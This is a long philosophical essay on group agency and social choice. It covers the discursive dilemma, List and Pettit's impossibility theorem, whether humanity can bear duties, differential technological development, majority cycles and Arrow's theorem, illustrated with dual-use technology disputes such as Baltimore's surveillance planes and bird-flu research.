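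A group agent has to keep its commitments consistent over time. Persistent Surveillance Systems signed a contract with Baltimore that would still have bound the company if every analyst had resigned the next day, and the company had to make its later decisions fit its earlier ones. According to Pettit, people can act together without meeting this requirement, because they might treat whatever most of them last voted for as the group's belief. The group's beliefs can then contradict each other even if each member's beliefs are consistent.

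### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose a panel of three may release a technology only if (p) the benefit is large and (q) someone can contain the misuse. All three accept this rule, and they vote as follows:

| Member | (p) Is the benefit large? | (q) Can someone contain the misuse? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

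Each member's views are consistent. The panel, however, has found by majority that both conditions hold and has also refused to release the technology.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts. Their example was a three-judge court that must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In their version, the doctrinal paradox, two ways of counting the votes give different verdicts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argue that the problem can arise in any group that judges connected questions, including promotions committees, public bodies and governments tied to a party programme. They were more interested in how simple majority voting on every question can leave a group with contradictory views, which they call the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2012) insists on keeping the two problems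 apart, and notes that later theory grew mainly out of the discursive dilemma.

With three conditions, a majority can accept each condition even though everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different condition, every condition gets two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose the purchase.

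### Why a better voting rule does not solve it

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They looked for a rule that would turn members' judgments into a collective set that is complete (the group takes a side on every question before it), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts). They also imposed three conditions on the rule:

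- The rule must work for every combination of rational views that the members might hold (universal domain).
- It must give all members' views the same weight, so that nothing changes if two members swap opinions (anonymity).
- It must settle each claim by looking only at members' views on that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

No rule can do all this when a group of two or more people has to judge two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

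The panel example proves the theorem for groups of three. A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C accept that p and q are not both true. Each statement has two supporters. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which two they are, and systematicity requires the rule to treat the statements alike, so the panel must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that p is false, that q is false, and that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

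Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who accepts neither, extends the proof to any larger odd number. Each pair gives every one of the three statements one more supporter, so their support stays equal. With an even number, it is enough for p and its denial to have equal support. *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* compares the theorem with Kenneth Arrow's earlier one about ranking options and finds them related but not identical.

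A group that wants consistent views must therefore relax one of the requirements. It can give up anonymity and let one member decide, since a single rational person doesn't have this problem. Or it can give up completeness. If the panel were larger and accepted a claim only when more than two thirds of members did, it could never accept all three conflicting statements. But it would often have no view, and it might accept p and q separately without accepting that both were true. Pettit similarly rejects unanimity because groups could not agree on many pressing questions. When a panel has no view, the existing rule also stays in place, which favours whoever likes that rule.

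Sometimes the pattern of members' opinions avoids the conflict. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that majority voting gives consistent results if members can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every claim, so the group's views are as consistent as that person's.

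Swiss voters seem to have come close to this on 23 September 1990. They approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants, with 54.5% in favour, and rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power, which got 47.1%. If the same people voted on both and nobody wanted the phase-out without the halt, then 47.1% wanted both, 45.5% wanted neither, and only 7.4% wanted the policy the country adopted. That policy was consistent because the 7.4% held a position between the other two groups and so were in the majority on both votes.

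The three panel members can't line up like this. A has to stand between B and C to separate supporters from opponents on both p and q, but that puts the two opponents of release on either side of its only supporter. The same problem is likely whenever people oppose a technology for different reasons, as they did in Baltimore, where one resident might have thought the planes were useless and another that they were too effective.

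### Votes on the reasons and votes on the result

Courts and committees often give up systematicity instead, by treating some questions as more basic than others. Under a premise-based procedure, the panel votes on p and q and deduces the rest from those votes, so it releases the technology. Under a conclusion-based procedure, each member works out an answer privately and the panel votes only on release, so it decides against release.

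When release depends on several conditions, voting on the premises permits release more often than voting on the conclusion. If most members favour release, most must also accept each condition, so any release that passes the conclusion-based vote also passes the premise-based one. But in cases like the one in the table, release passes the premise-based vote and fails the conclusion-based one.

How much this matters depends on how often members make mistakes. Suppose three members judge independently, and each is right about each condition 70% of the time. If both conditions hold, the panel releases the technology in about 61% of cases by voting on the premises and in about 49% by voting on the conclusion. If the benefit is large but nobody can contain the misuse, it releases the technology in about 17% and 11% of cases, respectively. A panel that handles engineered pathogens might well vote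 on the conclusion and accept that it will turn down more good proposals.

However, a panel that votes only on the conclusion can't truthfully explain its refusal in terms of the rule, because most members think the benefit is large and most think the misuse can be contained. Applicants then can't tell what to fix in a refused application or what to expect from the next one. List and Pettit point out that groups that answer to their own members or to outsiders have good reason to want principles they can apply again.

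The legal literature overlooked a third way to restore consistency. The panel could keep its refusal and its finding that the benefit is large, and conclude that nobody can contain the misuse. This would overrule the majority on q and put on record a finding about safety that most of the panel thinks is false, and that may affect later cases.

### Why group agents are made, not born

Pettit's slogan is that group agents are made, not born. People who vote together don't automatically form a group with coherent views, even if they are rational and share a purpose. Somebody has to check each new decision against earlier ones, and members have to accept results that most of them may dislike.

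He argues that groups with a purpose can hardly avoid doing this, because they must judge what to do and how, and those judgments go on record. Eventually the recorded judgments imply an answer to a new question before anyone has voted on it. Pettit's example is a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and considers in September whether to increase other spending. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would pay for other spending by cutting defence, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member's budget adds up, but majorities favour no new taxes, more defence spending and more other spending, and those three positions are inconsistent.

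Pettit writes that the party becomes a laughing stock if it follows the majority every time. It can take back a promise now and then, but if it did so whenever a new vote went the other way, nobody could rely on anything it announced. So it must usually let its earlier promises limit its later ones. Pettit calls this discipline "collectivizing reason" and thinks all purposive groups, from small research teams to states, are under great pressure to adopt it.

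In later work, Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Acquiescence is weaker than agreement, because members who think a decision is wrong can still let it stand as the group's decision and do their part.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises the puzzle that if a group becomes an agent by deciding to reason as a group, it seems that it must already be an agent to make that decision. Joint action offers a way out, at least for groups with founders. Several individuals with a shared plan can draw up a charter together, and the charter only later turns them and their successors into a group that holds views of its own. Groups that grew out of custom are harder to explain this way.

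### Lying to one's own committee

A premise-based procedure works as intended only if members vote honestly on the premises. Lars Moen, a political philosopher, argues that they often have reason not to. B, for example, thinks the benefit is large but opposes release because of the misuse. An honest vote on p would favor release. If B instead votes that the benefit is small, p fails by two votes to one and the technology is not released. C can block release in the same way by voting dishonestly on q. If both do this, the panel records that the benefit is small and that nobody can contain the misuse, though two of the three members believe the opposite of each finding.

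Moen concludes that groups may form false beliefs in this way, and that when they do, treating them as agents doesn't help explain or predict their behavior. In this example, an observer who knew what B and C wanted would predict the refusal better than one who relied on the panel's deliberations.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List studied such incentives in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007) and found that premise-based voting resists manipulation if members care mainly about the group getting the reasons right. If members care only about the outcome, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give the same results once everyone votes strategically. So premise-based voting may be no more permissive in practice, and the published reasons may lose much of their value.

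Institutions could limit the damage by having one panel judge the benefit and another the risk of misuse, so that no member votes on both, and by requiring each panel to publish evidence for its findings. This makes lying harder, but someone on the benefits panel who fears misuse still has a motive to vote no, even if they believe the benefit is real. A false belief doesn't disqualify a group from being an agent, since people deceive themselves too. Moen's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that outsiders can learn from the group's findings what its members have learned. This is a good reason to be careful with official findings in disputes over competing aims, where people often care far more about the outcome than about any one premise.

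### Real agents or useful fictions

Moen also rejects the claim that group agents are real. List and Pettit hold that some groups form and act on attitudes that we can't explain by looking at each member individually. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) replies that the members' interactions can explain these attitudes. On his view, the real agents are individuals, though group agency can be a useful fiction.

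Pettit had already defended realism about group agents against three kinds of fictionalism in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). Some people regard talk of group agents as metaphor. Others think the agency really belongs to particular individuals, such as the boss. Still others, to whom Moen seems closest, think the best theory of the social world can do without group agents.

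In the electrocution example, if the workers vote on the premises, their company buys the equipment even though every one of them opposes buying it. A realist can argue that the company's decision is therefore not a summary of theirs. Moen can answer that three individuals and a voting rule fully explain the purchase. The realist can reply that a supplier can judge whether the company will pay without knowing anything about the three individuals, and that the company's commitment would survive if all of them sold their shares. Moen can accept both points as reasons the fiction is useful.

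Who is right makes little difference to the governance of technology. Pretending that a company is an agent is useful only because contracts, managers and accounts keep its behaviour fairly consistent, and on Pettit's view these same things make it a real agent. A crowd without them doesn't meet his conditions, and nobody could predict anything by pretending it was an agent.

### Is Congress a "they"?

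Judges in the United States often ask what Congress intended. In October 2015 the government asked James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, to order Apple to help unlock a drug suspect's iPhone. No statute clearly required or forbade such an order. The government argued that the court could act because Congress had not prohibited it. Orenstein refused in February 2016, partly because Congress had considered but not adopted legislation that would have had the same effect. Both arguments draw a conclusion from Congress's silence, as one could reasonably do with a single person's silence.

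Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist at Harvard, attacked this kind of reasoning in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). He argued that legislatures, unlike individuals, don't have intentions. Members who vote for the same bill may want different things from it, and a different order of votes might have produced a different law. One member might oppose a bill on encryption because it weakened security, another because it helped the police too little, and a third because of an unrelated clause. Together they could defeat the bill without deciding what Apple must do.

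Ryan Doerfler, a legal scholar, agrees that the intent of Congress is a fiction but thinks Shepsle gives the wrong reason. In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017), he argues that Congress has no intent because it lacks a corporation's structure of delegation, not because members' intentions are hard to add up. Shareholders may disagree about nearly everything, but their board appoints managers who can form plans that count as the company's. Members of Congress have given nobody comparable authority to form intentions for all of them.

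If Shepsle is right, disagreement itself prevents any large body of people with competing aims from having a purpose, whereas if Doerfler is right, such a body could have one by authorising somebody to form it. Companies are good evidence for Doerfler's view, since they have plans even when their owners disagree. But delegation doesn't end the disagreement, and it gives people with opposed aims a strong reason to fight over who the delegate is.

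### From a company to humanity

A company meets the conditions easily. Siemens had built all 17 of the nuclear plants that Germany had at the start of 2011. That September, after the Fukushima disaster and the government's decision to abandon nuclear power, Siemens's chief executive announced that the company would leave the nuclear business. It would still make parts such as steam turbines, which coal and gas plants also use. Engineers at Siemens may have disagreed, but the company took in new information, revised its goal and acted on it. A company can therefore have one stable goal for a dual-use technology for as long as its owners and managers want it to. Many companies have the more general goal of making money and will serve any lawful use that is profitable.

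A ministry or government agency can also qualify as an agent, but somebody else sets its goals and may set several at once. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed private nuclear plants. Each of these could be a stable goal, but together they gave officials no settled answer when safety rules threatened to delay construction. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a separate body. An agency may also fail to act on its stated goal, as in Baltimore, where the police programme kept images that the city had promised to delete.

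States are less unified than companies, and their parts can work against each other. The American armed forces degraded the civilian GPS signal while the Coast Guard broadcast corrections to it. A state's legislature may also be a collection of members rather than a single agent. Still, a state has officials who gather information, laws and budgets that set goals, and people who carry them out. Its courts and cabinet spend much of their time making new decisions consistent with old ones. Pettit counts the states that rule over societies as group agents, and this seems right for states that function reasonably well.

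A state can keep one goal for decades while repeatedly changing another, as Germany has done with nuclear technology. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, and the treaty that settled reunification in 1990 reaffirmed that the country would not have nuclear weapons. No government since has abandoned that commitment. But on nuclear power, the government agreed a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000, and Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the extension in 2011. Each time, the state had a goal and the power to pursue it. The promise about weapons was probably easier to keep partly because Germany had made it to other states, which would have objected if it had changed course.

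When the last three German reactors closed on 15 April 2023, 59% of respondents to a survey for the broadcaster ARD thought the phase-out was wrong and 34% thought it was right. The state had a policy and closed the reactors, but German society had no policy of its own for the state to follow or defy. Some Germans wanted the reactors open and others wanted them shut, and the 59% is a summary of their opinions in Quinton's sense.

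Voters choose a democratic government and can remove it, so there is some truth in the objection that a democratic state simply is the society, organised so that it can act. But it is the organisation that meets the conditions for agency, and it requires much less of citizens than a company requires of its managers. A manager who loses an argument about the company's direction has to carry out the decision or leave, whereas a citizen who loses an argument about reactors must obey the law but may go on saying that it is wrong, sue the government and campaign for a party that will repeal it. The losing side in a free society can therefore keep its own aim and may win next time.

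This is why a state can hold a goal that its society doesn't. For the society to hold the goal as one agent, its members would have to treat past decisions as settled premises for what they thought and did next. If Rawls was right that free institutions produce lasting disagreement, a government could make them do so only by force. The same applies to a city. Judge Gregory declined to say who speaks for "the community" in Baltimore. The mayor speaks for the city government, but on Pettit's account nobody speaks for the community unless its members have authorised a voice.

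Humanity is even further from being an agent. It has no common procedure for forming beliefs, no officials and no budget, though philosophers such as Toby Ord find it useful to ask what humanity should do. The United Nations and its agencies do have procedures, but their members are states. Eradicating smallpox may have been the closest humanity has come to a common goal. The World Health Organization coordinated the effort and declared it complete in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept stocks of the virus. In 1996 the organisation's member states agreed to have the stocks destroyed by the end of June 1999. But some governments wanted the virus for research on vaccines and drugs, in case somebody used smallpox as a weapon, and the members postponed the destruction in 1999 and again in 2002.

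## What "we should" means when nobody can act as "we"

People usually ask moral questions on their own behalf, and sometimes on behalf of their country. Late in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked readers of *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* to take the wider perspective of everyone who has ever lived, the nearly eight billion people alive now, and all the generations to come. He did so because nuclear weapons already give people the power to destroy themselves, and engineered pandemics may do the same. He compared humanity to an adolescent who is getting stronger but still takes short-term benefits and neglects long-term costs.

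Ord concedes that humanity is "not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and compete with each other. But he argues that this is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

Disagreement alone wouldn't invalidate the comparison. Siemens could leave nuclear power even if its engineers objected, because its board and managers could act for the company. Someone who thought Siemens should stop building reactors could write to its chief executive, but nobody can decide on humanity's behalf to stop making viruses more contagious. Most of the people Ord counts as part of humanity can't act at all, because they are dead or not yet born.

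The comparison works better for interests than for duties. A baby has an interest in clean air, and so do the world's asthmatics, though neither the baby nor the asthmatics as a group can decide anything. So it makes sense to say that a pandemic would be bad for humanity. But Ord also asks what responsibilities "we collectively bear", and writes that "we can pull back from the brink if we choose". Those claims require somebody who can choose. Comparing humanity to an adolescent obscures this difficulty, because an adolescent who gives up a pleasure also avoids the later harm, but when a society gives up a technology, some people may lose the benefit while others escape the harm.

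### The argument from agency

Many philosophers doubt that humanity can have duties, and their reasoning fits into a short argument:

1. Only agents can bear duties.
2. An unstructured group, meaning a set of people with no shared procedure for deciding and acting, is not an agent.
3. Humanity is an unstructured group.

It follows that humanity has no duties, including any duty to control dangerous technology. The third premise is hard to dispute. The second is true on Pettit's account of group agents and on most others.

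The philosopher Bill Wringe rejects the first premise because of cases like one in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014), in which someone is starving during a drought in a failed state. Everyone nearby is starving too, and the state can't help. If she has a right to food, somebody must have a duty to see that she can get it, but no particular person or organisation seems to have that duty. Wringe concludes that it falls on everyone alive, as a bearer of last resort. Sceptics can reply that the case shows how bad her situation is, but not that such a duty exists.

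One defence of the first premise is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and a group that isn't an agent can't do anything. Wringe answers in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that such a group might become an agent. Its members can found an organisation, just as individuals found companies, and no purely logical argument rules this out for the whole world.

Holly Lawford-Smith, another philosopher, objects that a group can't do something if it has no practical way of organising itself to do it. Her example is the German army under Hitler. Suitably organised soldiers could have brought him down, but she thinks the army as it was could not, and so was not to blame. Wringe replies that the army was to blame as an institution, even if no single soldier could count on the others. He may be right about the army, which had a structure and an ethos that people could criticise.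 But the dispute is about humanity, which has no such structure, so his reply does little to answer her objection.

The other defence is that a claim about duty must have an addressee, someone who might behave differently after accepting it. Wringe agrees, but denies that the addressee has to be the one who bears the duty. When small children at a theatre ought to be quiet, he says, their parents are the addressees. The parents have a separate duty to see that the children are quiet, and to do something if they aren't.

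Wringe's political example is Germany in 1945, when the country had no working state. Suppose the German people had a duty to hold the Nazi leaders legally liable. No individual German could put anyone on trial, but individuals could help build a state with fair courts, and Wringe thinks the people's duty gave them a reason to do so.

### Duties that people hold together

Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks this treats two duties as one. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) argues that parents can have a duty to teach their children to be considerate, but nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. Wringe later replied that the two duties are distinct but connected, because the group's duty explains why its members have theirs.

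Schwenkenbecher has an alternative that keeps the first premise. Five strangers see a car crash, and the driver will die unless they all help. Two of them warn the traffic, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of the five could have saved him alone, so none had a duty to do so. The five are not a group agent either. Schwenkenbecher says they hold the duty jointly, much as two people can dance together without becoming a third person who dances.

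Each stranger must do her part only until she has reason to believe that the driver is safe or that too few of the others will help. This condition creates a loophole, because if everyone says "I will if you will" and then waits, they can all fail to help without breaking a promise. Schwenkenbecher adopts political philosopher Robert Goodin's solution, in which each person adds a second promise: "I will, if you will if I will." Everyone's first promise meets the condition in everyone else's second promise, so they are all committed to act.

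Scientists have managed something similar with a dual-use technology. In January 2012, during the dispute over experiments that altered bird flu, about forty influenza researchers announced they would stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. They had no constitution or chief executive, but they were few enough to sign the same letter and notice if anyone resumed the experiments.

Schwenkenbecher denies that humanity as a whole can hold a joint duty. People who act jointly need a common goal and some reason to believe that the others will contribute, and billions of strangers have neither. She accepts that this is a fact about the world as it is, and that smaller groups may well have joint duties. Promising to found an organisation that will solve the problem does not remove the difficulty. People may have a duty to help found it, but once it exists, no single founder controls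 its decisions.

For technologies that people want for opposed ends, her requirement that people share a goal matters more than the number of people. The strangers at the crash all want the driver to live. Baltimore's residents could talk to each other and attend the same meetings, but some wanted the planes to fly and others wanted them gone. Better communication would not have given them a joint duty to keep the planes or to remove them.

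### Able but not obliged

In *Abilities and Obligations*, Stephanie Collins separates what a group can do from what it ought to do. She holds that an unstructured group is able to produce an outcome if each member can do things that form part of a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. By this definition, a mob can storm the US Capitol and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable, even though nobody could do either alone. Fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to all hit the bull's eye at darts that evening, because they would succeed only by a fluke.

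Collins thinks humanity has no duty to halt climate change, even though it probably could, because only something that can make decisions can bear a duty, and unstructured groups like humanity can't make decisions.

She supports the first claim by arguing that duties are meant to guide action, and that people who demand or advise something leave the decision to whoever they are speaking to. Nobody makes demands of a volcano, because a volcano can't decide anything. For the second, she considers cases where a crowd might seem to decide. If every human being decided to help halt climate change, there would be billions of decisions, each under one person's control. If some people persuaded the rest, the rest would still have made up their own minds. Promises of the "I will if you will" kind don't produce a group decision either, just as a driver can resolve to turn left if the car in front does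 without the two drivers deciding anything together.

Collins first made a version of this argument in her book *Group Duties* (2019), which linked duties to moral praise. Björnsson replied in *Group duties without decision-making procedures* with the case of Fara, who is destitute but returns a stranger's wallet without considering keeping it. Fara has done her duty not to steal, apparently without deciding anything. If an unconscious process in her head counts as a decision, it is hard to deny that strangers on a beach decide something when they spontaneously form a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer.

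This is a good objection to Collins's book, but it is weaker against her later argument, which no longer relies on praise and limits its conclusion to very large groups. She allows that two people may have a joint duty. But she says that if a voice from the sky told everyone to "halt climate change", each listener would feel that it overestimated what they could do.

Björnsson also suggests a compromise. Collins treats "the strangers ought to save the swimmer" as shorthand for each stranger's duties to respond to the others. Björnsson argues that if this shorthand is ever correct, the group does have a duty, which derives from its members' duties.

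The economist Michael Bacharach's theory of team reasoning gives another reason to keep the word "we". Suppose two people who can't communicate see a swimmer in trouble. They could both swim out, or they could phone for help, which also takes both of them because one has the phone and the other knows the number. Swimming out is the best plan, but if they try different plans, the swimmer drowns. Asking only "what should I do?" doesn't help either of them choose, because the answer is "whatever the other person does". Someone who asks "what should we do?" sees that they should both swim, and so swims out.

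"We should" can therefore guide people who aren't a group agent, if they agree on which plan is best and know that they agree. If one of them thinks the swimmer is a murderer escaping from the police, they answer the question differently and the method no longer works. *The Epistemology of Group Duties* also suggests that philosophers start with what the people involved know, and only then ask what kind of group they form.

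### Better people or better groups

Lawford-Smith's complaint is more practical. She thinks claims about the duties of unorganised groups are impotent, because they require action from something that can't act and don't tell any of its members what to do. In one of her examples, three friends come across a car that will move only if all three push. Two dislike the driver and sit down by the road. The third has no duty to push uselessly on her own.

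She allows two exceptions, in which "we should" means "each of us should". One is where everyone must cooperate, as when a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains. The other is where every contribution helps, as with donations for mosquito nets. In the governance of biotechnology, more money for vaccine research usually helps even if other donors give nothing. But checking orders for synthetic DNA is more like the plastic bags, because a customer whom most companies refuse can still order from one that doesn't check.

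For everything else, Lawford-Smith makes two proposals. Societies can try to produce better people, who notice what others are doing and fit in with it. For instance, a student who finds others painting protest signs starts fixing the signs to poles without anyone telling her to. This works when the goal is common and the jobs are obvious. When they aren't, people should build better groups, which can decide and assign roles. Individuals then have duties to take the first steps, by saying they are willing to cooperate, acting when others have said the same, and persuading those who haven't.

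She admits that, on this view, nobody may call the suffering from a disaster avoidable if nobody was in a position to prevent it. People can still regret it and blame individuals who never offered to help, but not offering seems a small failing next to the harm. She also admits that willing people may fail to agree on what their new organisation is for, which is usually the first obstacle in disputes over dual-use technology.

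These philosophers give different reasons why a scientist should help to set up a safety board, but they largely agree that she should. Wringe thinks that when a group's failure to carry out a duty would violate the basic rights of many people, each member should do what she can to promote ways of organising that would let the group carry it out. Collins gives individuals duties that derive from the harm itself. As the review of *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, her view leaves people with a considerable responsibility to work out how to cooperate.

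### Who disappears into "humanity"

"Humanity" can obscure who did what in the past, as well as who must act in future. In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed calling the present geological epoch the Anthropocene, the epoch of human beings. In 2024 geologists voted against making it official, but many people still use the name.

Sharp's *Not all Humans* reviews objections to the term "Anthropocene" from critics who think it blames everybody for what a few people did. The historians Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz ask whether the Yanomami, who hunt and garden in the Amazon without fossil fuels, should feel responsible for climate change. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg trace the fossil economy to a small group of British men who owned steam engines and used them against much of the world. Other critics have proposed alternative names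 such as "Capitalocene" and "Anglocene".

Sharp agrees that humanity did not wreck the climate as a single agent, but she thinks the critics often go too far the other way and look for villains. She reminds the Marxists among them that Marx refused to blame individual capitalists for a system they did not control. Blaming one small group encourages people to seek compensation from it, and may lead them to overlook the many other places they could intervene.

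Her warning applies to weapons as well. Ord writes that with nuclear weapons humanity reached the point where "we could destroy ourselves". Only nine states have such weapons, and most of the people a nuclear war would kill have never had a say in whether anyone built them. But someone who wants fewer warheads needs to look beyond those nine governments to the companies that supply them, the allies that rely on them for protection and the voters who support them.

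### "Protective technologies first"

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this strategy differential technological development. Ord endorsed it in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that it may be too hard to prevent a risky technology altogether, but people may be able to get protection against it sooner.

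As a view about what would be good, this is plausible. It is clearly better to have a vaccine before the virus than after. As an instruction, "we should develop protective technologies before dangerous ones" has no addressee. To be of use against engineered pandemics, for example, it has to become several instructions:

- **Funders** can pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, for better masks and for faster tests. They can turn down proposals to make viruses more contagious until the protection exists. They can't stop other funders from accepting those proposals.
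- **Legislators** can require companies to check orders for synthetic DNA. They can also promise to buy protective equipment that has few customers between pandemics. Their laws have little force abroad.
- **Laboratories** can do their defensive work first and postpone a risky experiment if their rivals do the same. They should add Goodin's second promise, since laboratories that say only "if you do" may all carry on.

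The list is longer and duller than the slogan, but each reader can tell which part is theirs, what it will cost and who is to blame if it doesn't happen. The list also shows that nobody controls the order in which technologies arrive. A funder can bring a vaccine forward by some years, but whether it comes first depends on what everyone else does.

The instructions are compatible only if the people who receive them agree on which technologies are protective. The scientists who altered bird flu in 2011 thought their work was protective. They argued that if health officials knew which mutations let the virus spread between mammals, they could watch for those mutations in poultry and prepare vaccines. Their critics thought the altered virus was itself a danger that people needed protection from. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza and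 two other kinds of virus more dangerous, and in December 2017 it allowed funding again, subject to a special review. Someone who accepts Bostrom's principle could defend either decision.

Defences against nuclear missiles raise the same problem. Although they only destroy incoming weapons, a country with good enough defences might strike first and expect to survive the retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that severely limited such defences, because each feared what the other might do if protected. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

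When people disagree in this way, the rewritten advice no longer gives them the common order of development that the slogan seemed to offer. A funder may speed up research that a legislator is trying to slow down, while a laboratory waits for a vaccine that nobody is paying for. All three may believe they are putting protection first. In Baltimore, the security bloc would call the planes protective and the liberties bloc would call them dangerous, so both could accept Bostrom's principle and still disagree about the planes. The principle cannot guide anyone there until somebody decides which description the city will act on.

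## Why voting may not settle which uses to allow

A vote can settle a disagreement about which uses of a technology to allow when there are only two policies to choose between. The losers may hate the result, but they can see that more people wanted it than wanted the alternative. When there are three or more policies, for every policy there may be another that a majority prefers, and the winner may depend on who arranged the votes.

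### A majority against every policy

The three invented blocs in Baltimore rank their three policies like this:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Police only | Ban | Open sale |
| Liberties | Ban | Open sale | Police only |
| Business | Open sale | Police only | Ban |

Each bloc's second choice comes from what it fears. Security would rather have no footage than footage that a gang can buy. Liberties would rather let everyone consult the footage than let only the police do so, since reporters and defence lawyers could then use it to check on the police. Business would rather sell only to the police than have no customers.

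Suppose the blocs are the same size. Police-only use beats a ban by two to one, because the security and business blocs both prefer it. A ban beats open sale with the votes of the security and liberties blocs, and open sale beats police-only use with the votes of the liberties and business blocs. This is a majority cycle, in which two of the three blocs prefer the same alternative to whatever the city chooses. The blocs don't have to be equal for this to happen. As long as each has less than half the voters, any two can outvote the third.

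The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785. Theorists call an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote a Condorcet winner, and this case has none. The majority preferences are inconsistent even though each bloc's are consistent, much as the three-member panel contradicted itself although none of its members did.

### The power of whoever orders the votes

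A council can always get a result by voting on two policies and then putting the winner against the remaining one. The result depends on the order:

| First vote | Joins in the final vote | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner if all plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only or ban | Open sale | Open sale | Ban |
| Ban or open sale | Police only | Police only | Open sale |
| Open sale or police only | Ban | Ban | Police only |

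If everyone votes honestly, the policy that enters the voting last wins. A chair who knows how the voters rank the three policies can therefore get any of them adopted by choosing the order of the votes, without breaking a rule or changing anyone's mind.

The blocs may anticipate this and vote strategically. Suppose the first vote is between police-only use and a ban, and the winner faces open sale. The security bloc likes police-only use best, but knows it would lose to open sale, which the bloc likes least, whereas a ban would beat open sale. So the bloc votes for the ban. Strategic voting changes which order the chair should choose to get a particular result, but the chair can still get any of the three.

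Many legislatures vote on amendments first and on the existing law last. In that order, honest voters will keep a ban if one is already in place, but the same voters will keep police-only use if the police are already flying. A survey that asks whether people support the planes, like the one in which 55% said yes, can't show this because it doesn't ask for their second choice.

If the council can reopen the question, the losers can always find a majority for some other policy. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) describes pluralists who answered claims of constant cycling by arguing that it is good for democracy. The usual explanation is that people who may win next year have less reason to give up on elections. This is somewhat reassuring for a tax, which the next council can repeal, but a city that allows open sale for a year can't get back the images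 the company has sold.

### What Arrow proved

The trouble might seem to come from voting on pairs. The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that it goes deeper. He looked for a rule that would turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The rule must work for every combination of rankings that people might hold (unrestricted domain).
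- It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree (weak Pareto).
- There must be no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think (non-dictatorship).
- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

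No rule meets all five.

A simpler version of the proof applies to the three blocs if the rule must also treat the blocs alike and the policies alike. Independence then requires the rule to handle every two-to-one split the same way. The blocs' rankings produce the cycle if the two always win, and the cycle runs backwards if the one always wins. The only other option is to call every such split a tie.

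But suppose opinions change. Security now ranks police only first, then open sale, then a ban. Liberties ranks a ban first, then police only, then open sale. Business ranks police only first, then a ban, then open sale. The blocs split two to one between police only and a ban, and also between a ban and open sale, so both pairs tie. Police only and open sale must therefore tie too, although all three blocs prefer police only. Arrow reached the same contradiction using a much weaker condition than equal treatment, that nobody be a dictator.

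The theorem applies only to choices among three or more policies, and only to voting rules that use nothing but people's rankings of them. It doesn't imply that cycles are common, since a rule that fails for some combinations of opinions may work for the ones people actually hold.

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was asking a group to be rational in the way that a person is. If a society isn't an agent, it is unclear why its preferences should be consistent. Arrow later gave a better reason for requiring consistency, which is that it keeps the final choice from depending on the order in which options are considered. Even someone who sees Baltimore as only a collection of individuals can object if the order of business at a meeting decides whether planes film them.

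Relaxing Arrow's consistency requirement slightly doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a rule may treat ties inconsistently but must meet Arrow's other conditions, a fixed group gets whatever all its members want, and each member has a veto.

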